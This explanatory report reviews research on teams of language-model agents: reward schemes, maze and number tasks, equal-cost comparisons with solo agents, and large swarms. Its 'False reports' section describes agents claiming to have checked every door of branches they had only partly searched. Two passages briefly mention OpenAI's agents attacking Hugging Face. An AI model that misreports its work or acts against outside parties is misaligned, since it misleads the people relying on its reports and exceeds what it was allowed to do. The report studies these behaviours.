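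Nothing suggests that the agents reasoned their way to being selfish. Those that never sent a message mentioned rewards or credit in about 1% of their turns and planned to send their number in 47%. The distraction seen earlier explains much of the silence. Late in training, 54% of agents whose first turn was interrupted never sent anything, compared with 16% of the others. Training with the team reward had removed this habit, but the individual reward gave the model no reason to lose it. Both conditions used the same prompts, which told agents that the whole team shared one reward, so the actual reward affected their behavior more than what they were told about it.

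### Searching a maze

In the second task, any agent can succeed alone, so a team has to compete with *best-of-N*, in which $N$ agents work separately and the attempt counts as solved if any of them succeeds. The agents look for the exit of a maze with 391 rooms. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, every corridor takes ten moves, and the exit is one of 27 dead ends. The shortest route takes 30 moves. A full search can take up to 780 moves, and a single agent usually can't finish one with 8,192 tokens. The agents all start in the same room of identical copies of the maze and see the doors listed in the same order, so agents with similar habits waste effort searching the same corridors.

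Jha and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the team model practised in smaller mazes by imitating scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and reported the branches they had finished. The solo model imitated explorers that searched the same mazes without sending messages. During reinforcement learning, both models practised on the same problems, with equal numbers of agent attempts and the same token limit for each agent. The table gives success with four agents on 32 new mazes, each tested six times.

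| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo training, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team reward with messages, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Solo training, best of four, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

Most of the team's ability in the maze came from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning added 4.7 points to the team's score, and the agents kept using the two kinds of message from the script. Without demonstrations, the team learned to send more messages but did no better than four solo agents. The maze results are therefore weaker evidence than the number task results that agents can learn to cooperate from the reward alone.

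The team's 9.4-point lead over solo agents is a fairer measure of what communication adds than the 19-point drop when messages were removed. The model in that no-message control had learned from explorers that talked, and when it could not talk, its agents tended to pick the first door on the list. Solo agents spread out by chance, with 36%, 32% and 32% of first moves going to the three doors, so they solved 80% of the mazes without communicating.

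That lead has a standard error of 3.1 points and a p-value of about 0.03, which would ordinarily count as significant. But Jha and colleagues made two such comparisons, and correcting for that doubles the p-value to about 0.06. So the largest gain over best-of-N, which the paper's abstract gives as "up to 9.4 percentage points", narrowly misses significance under the paper's own correction.

The results are also uncertain because Jha and colleagues trained each model only once. The six repetitions measure how much the same model varies between attempts, not how much results would vary between training runs. The solo model lost 1.6 points during its run. If another solo run had gained 4.7 points, as the team did, the team's lead would shrink to about 3. Chance differences between training runs would not easily explain the gaps of 58 and 81 points in the number task.

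Individual rewards did about as well as the team reward here. Jha and colleagues explain that every agent can reach the exit, so reports from teammates help each one earn its own reward. But the attempt ends as soon as one agent gets out, so at most one agent is rewarded. An agent that shares a good lead may help a teammate get out first, which could lead some agents to stop sharing. They may have kept sharing because the demonstrations had already taught them to, and reinforcement learning changed little afterwards. An experiment without demonstrations, in a maze where every agent could earn a reward, would help distinguish the two explanations.

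The two tasks are also relevant to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents helped one another even though doing so didn't benefit their own tasks. In the number task, agents learned to share in this way under a team reward and gradually stopped under an individual reward. In the maze, agents that had learned to share from examples kept sharing under individual rewards. Generous behaviour is therefore consistent with past training on team rewards, but doesn't prove it.

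### False reports

The maze reward depends on whether someone finds the exit, so the truth of the messages affects it only indirectly. When an agent had visited every room of a branch before reporting it empty, the report was never wrong. When it had seen half the branch or less, the report was wrong 13% of the time, and in 65% of these false reports the agent said it had checked every door. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

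Training only reduced the share of teams in which an agent read a false report from 12.0% to 10.0%, a change barely larger than its margin of error. A false report often does no damage, because another agent may find the exit anyway, and training then reinforces the report along with everything else the team wrote. Jha and colleagues suggest training agents to track whether their teammates' reports are justified. In this maze, a program could check every report against the rooms its sender had visited, so it would be easy to test whether a small penalty for unsupported claims helps.

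### Larger teams

Every team had four agents during training, and Jha and colleagues then tested the same models in teams of up to sixteen. The number task gets harder as a team grows, because at least one agent has to receive every number. If each teammate's number reaches a given agent with probability 0.95, that agent has the full set 86% of the time in a team of four, 70% in a team of eight and 46% in a team of sixteen. Agents in larger teams also have more messages to read within the same token limit.

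The model trained with a team reward solved about 55% of problems with eight agents, down from 93% with four. The imitation model, one of the controls, solved about 2%, so the paper's claim of "over 25×" more problems is accurate but depends on how poorly that control did. At twelve agents the team-reward model led both controls by 17.7 points, and at sixteen every method performed poorly. What the model had learned carried over to teams it had never trained in, but it was not reliable enough for large ones.

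In the maze, extra agents help even if they never communicate, so the solo agents catch up.

| Agents | Team's lead over solo agents, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The lead at six agents is still significant after correction for multiple tests. With eight or more agents, both kinds of group solve nearly every maze, so messages can help little. Four communicating agents did almost as well as six solo ones, and six communicating agents almost as well as eight solo ones, so in this maze communication helps about as much as adding two agents. The first row shows that the team model, working alone, did 8.3 points worse than the model trained alone.

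Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their two tasks and small models may not represent the work swarms do in practice. Both tasks have one correct result that a program can recognise. The agents in these tasks can't compete over files, harm outsiders or deceive a scorer, so their success doesn't show how a team trained this way would behave when it could gain by doing any of these.

### The Hugging Face reproduction

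Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, repeated the number task and published instructions on 26 November. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), four copies of Qwen3-0.6B raised their success rate on the training problems from 6.56% to 82.34% over 75 training updates. The tokens generated in each team attempt fell by 37.4%. Oaoage's *TRL* (2026) adds that these figures compare averages over the first five and last five updates, that the token count fell from about 13,000 to 8,000, and that the trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems.

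That is 81%, after fewer than half the updates Jha and colleagues used. The result makes it much less likely that their 93% came from one lucky training run. A separate run with TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, reached 60.9% on new problems after 50 updates.

The reproduction is also cheap. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) puts its example run at about five hours on two H200 GPUs, or roughly $50. 智东西 quotes Ben Burtenshaw, the first of the post's two writers, as saying about $20. At either price, a student could add the missing repeat runs or try the individual reward with a baseline that leaves out teammates.

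Hugging Face compared the trained team with an untrained one that had eight attempts at each problem. oaoage reports that the untrained team solved 37.5% of problems in at least one attempt, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. Eight independent attempts, each with a 6.56% chance of success, would solve about 42%, so the extra attempts helped roughly as much as chance predicts. The trained team solved more than twice as many problems in a single attempt, with about a thirteenth of the tokens.

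Both sides of this comparison are teams, so it measures the value of training. It does not compare a team with a single agent on an equal budget. The number task could not do that fairly, because a single agent would either have to guess the other three numbers or be given all four and only have to sort them. 智东西 reports that later posts in the series will give a team and a single agent the same budget on tasks that one agent can complete alone.

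## What extra agents add at equal cost, 2025–2026

A team that outscores a single agent has usually made more attempts and written more tokens, so its score alone doesn't show that the agents helped one another. Suppose one agent solves a task 30% of the time. With four agents that never exchange a message, the chance that at least one solves it is $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$, and with sixteen it is $1 - 0.7^{16} = 99.7\%$.

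These figures assume that every attempt has an independent 30% chance of success. If the model always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. If four agents behave like two, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 76% to 51%. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is hard without a verifier.

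More agents can also make a task harder if each holds a fact needed for the answer, as in the s³ number task. With sixteen agents and transfers that work 70% of the time, a given agent receives all fifteen missing facts with probability $0.7^{15} \approx 0.47\%$. Even if any of the sixteen can submit the answer, the team succeeds at most $16 \times 0.47\% = 7.6\%$ of the time. A team of four would succeed 81% of the time.

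### Fair comparisons

| Comparison | What both sides get | What a lead for the team would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | The same total number of tokens, or the same money | The team gets more out of the same computation |
| Equal time | The same number of hours | The team is faster, whatever it costs |
| Best-of-N | N agents with the same allowance each | Communication adds something beyond the extra attempts |

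A team's lead over a solo agent can depend on whether the two are compared at equal cost or equal time. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a solo agent each tried to speed up a piece of AI software. After spending $200 each, they were nearly level, with the team's version 5.6% faster and the solo agent's 4.7% faster. The team had taken 8 hours and the solo agent 20. After 20 hours, the team had spent $509 and made the software 8.3% faster. On another task, the team led even at equal cost, with a 2.13-fold speed-up for $300 against the solo agent's 1.65-fold. These are single runs, so chance could account for some of the differences.

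### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial system that used an orchestrator and sub-agents to search for information. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, it scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

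The team and the single agent did not have equal token budgets. Anthropic says that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If those averages held in the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their using enough tokens. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists BrowseComp scores of 83.73% for the best single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent system, a gap of under 3 points.

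A fair comparison also has to give both methods the same task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Independent agents, which Anthropic had told to search only the projects' core code, found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. About half of the team's finds lay outside the core code, and within it Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token.

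### Teams that beat ample solo resources

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Park and colleagues who trained debating agents) provides the best evidence that communication adds more than extra attempts. Identical agents shared a folder and had no leader or roles. They were prompted to claim different approaches, post results with evidence, and adopt a teammate's approach only if it was clearly better.

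The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games, with 64 solo attempts at each game and 20 by each size of team.

| Agents | Games solved by the best of that many solo agents | Games solved by the team | Solo agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

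The team of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, so these averages depend on a few large gains. On one game, the team succeeded 65% of the time, while all 64 solo attempts failed. Luck is unlikely to explain this difference, because 64 straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, and even at that rate, at least one of five solo agents would succeed only 21% of the time.

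The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of solo agents. But matching a team's score by adding solo agents took 3.8 times the team's tokens for a team of three and 4.9 times for a team of five. These counts include only the tokens agents wrote, not those they read in teammates' messages.

Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of moves on two games where communication had helped. It never finished the first game, which the team of five finished in 15% of attempts. It finished the second in at most 10% of attempts, compared with 65% for the team. But when five agents shared one agent's usual number of moves, they did worse than one agent alone. Solo agents also led on the full set of games until each had written about 400,000 tokens, because coordination takes effort before it helps.

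To explain the gains, the researchers compare two ways of finishing a task that has several steps. If $X_{ij}$ is the time agent $i$ needs for step $j$, the finishing times are

$$T_{\text{solo}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}.$$

Suppose agent A needs 1 hour for the first step of a task and 5 for the second, while agent B needs 4 and 2. Each takes 6 hours alone, but if A does the first step and B does the second, they finish in 3. One team did something similar when packing shapes into a small box. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most filled cells, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message and made it fast, and a third extended it to the walls of the box. That team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best solo agent. The 20 teams of three had the same total agent-hours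 as the 60 solo agents.

This kind of relay requires a check that shows the agents which partial result is better. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, runs its official check only at the end. Pairs of communicating agents scored 60.67%, single agents 52.53%, and the best of two solo agents 62.36%. The pairs trailed the best of two solo agents by 1.7 points, or one to two tasks, which shows no benefit from communication and is little evidence of harm.

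*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports another negative result, from the household game ALFWorld. A team of agents did not beat a single agent that made the same number of model calls. When the team used two to three times the computation, it only tied the single agent, at 73.9% each.

### One large team or several small ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, split 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up GPU programs and writing formal proofs. The ten teams beat the best of 100 solo agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested one.

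The average gain over solo agents was 27%, but it falls to about 12% without one proof task, where the score nearly tripled.

The researchers explain the result with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N,$$

where $a_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, solo agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92.1. A single team of 100 is only one draw and gets no such bonus.

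Both sides of the comparison had equal numbers of agents and hours, but not equal tokens. Each task had only 10 or 11 teams, so the best-of-ten results come from little more than one set of ten.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the teams' shared forum with a manager agent that assigned all the work. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than solo agents, partly because workers had to wait for the manager. The manager was an ordinary model with instructions, so the result may not apply to a trained orchestrator like Kimi's.

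### Ord's estimate of the cost of speed

Even when extra agents don't raise the final score, they can reach it sooner, as Kimi's swarm did. Understanding AI reports a similar pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up with more time. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest gain. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), however, teams took longer and cost more than solo agents on a programming benchmark, though they scored higher.

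Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes the loss with an exponent $\lambda$ that economists use for human teams. $N$ agents work $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, so they use $N^{1-\lambda}$ times as much labour in total. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing is lost, and at $\lambda = 0$ extra agents bring no speed at all. According to Understanding AI, Ord puts the exponent for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for people. For 100 agents, that gives:

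| Exponent | Speed compared with one agent | Total labour compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 4 times |

At an exponent of 0.6, 100 agents would finish a 100-hour job in 6.3 hours but use 630 agent-hours. The formula applies only to jobs that one agent would eventually finish, so it cannot describe a game that solo agents never solve.

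### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that an initially smooth flow can reach unlimited speeds within a finite time, which would settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message per 48,000 tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

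OpenAI's staff organised part of the effort. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups, and switched to a further-trained model partway through.

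OpenAI had no smaller group to compare the result with. In Patel's interview, Noam Brown says there isn't very good science on swarms of this size. Understanding AI quotes him as giving most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

Brown's 10% is a judgement, and it is difficult for the same reason as dividing credit between two agents who are both needed. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, but a single copy of this one might have taken years. If Ord's exponent of 0.6 applied, 10,000 agents would work about 250 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed about two and a half years, and 1,000 agents about two weeks. These figures are rough because Ord's estimate is for a different model, but they show how a swarm could deserve most of the credit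 for finishing the proof within four days, even if it deserves little credit for the proof itself.

### How teams fail

Wang and colleagues cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that multi-agent systems often fail because of their design and weak checking of results. Anthropic's early research agents had similar design problems. They created 50 sub-agents for simple questions, repeated one another's searches and distracted one another with updates. Anthropic then wrote more detailed prompts, with instructions to use one agent for simple questions and more than ten only for complex research.

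In larger teams, many agents may do nothing. *Worse Together* (2026) tested agents that worked for different users and shared a limited resource. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sonnet 5, the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. Teams of eight and sixteen scored below the single-agent baselines. Low participation and spending on work that agents never finished were both correlated with low scores, but this doesn't establish the cause.

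Even agents that take part may not share the decisive facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from sharing or weighing the evidence, not from the difficulty of the decision.

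Copies of a model can also waste effort by making the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them created code branches with the same name.

In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long cooperative tasks, ideal communication raised success only from 52% to 60%. The remaining failures suggest that long-term planning and dividing resources are difficult even when agents are well informed.

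### Which agents had trained together

| System | What prepared the agents for teamwork |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Mainly prompts |
| Anthropic's 45 agents searching for flaws | A prompt and a shared forum |
| Teams tested by Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | Prompts and shared files or a forum, with existing models |
| Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm | Reinforcement learning for the orchestrator only |
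| Avalon-M1 and s³ | Reinforcement learning for the whole team |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Undisclosed |

OpenAI trains some models alongside other agents, but it doesn't say in its account of the Navier–Stokes run whether this model was one of them. Understanding AI doesn't give training details for the Opus 5.5 results either.

The most careful comparisons therefore measure how much existing models gain from a prompt and a place to share their work. Joint training could raise that gain by teaching agents when to speak and what to pass on, or lower it by also improving the solo agents. The maze experiment with s³ comes closest to testing this, since it trained both the team and the solo agents, but its result was inconclusive.
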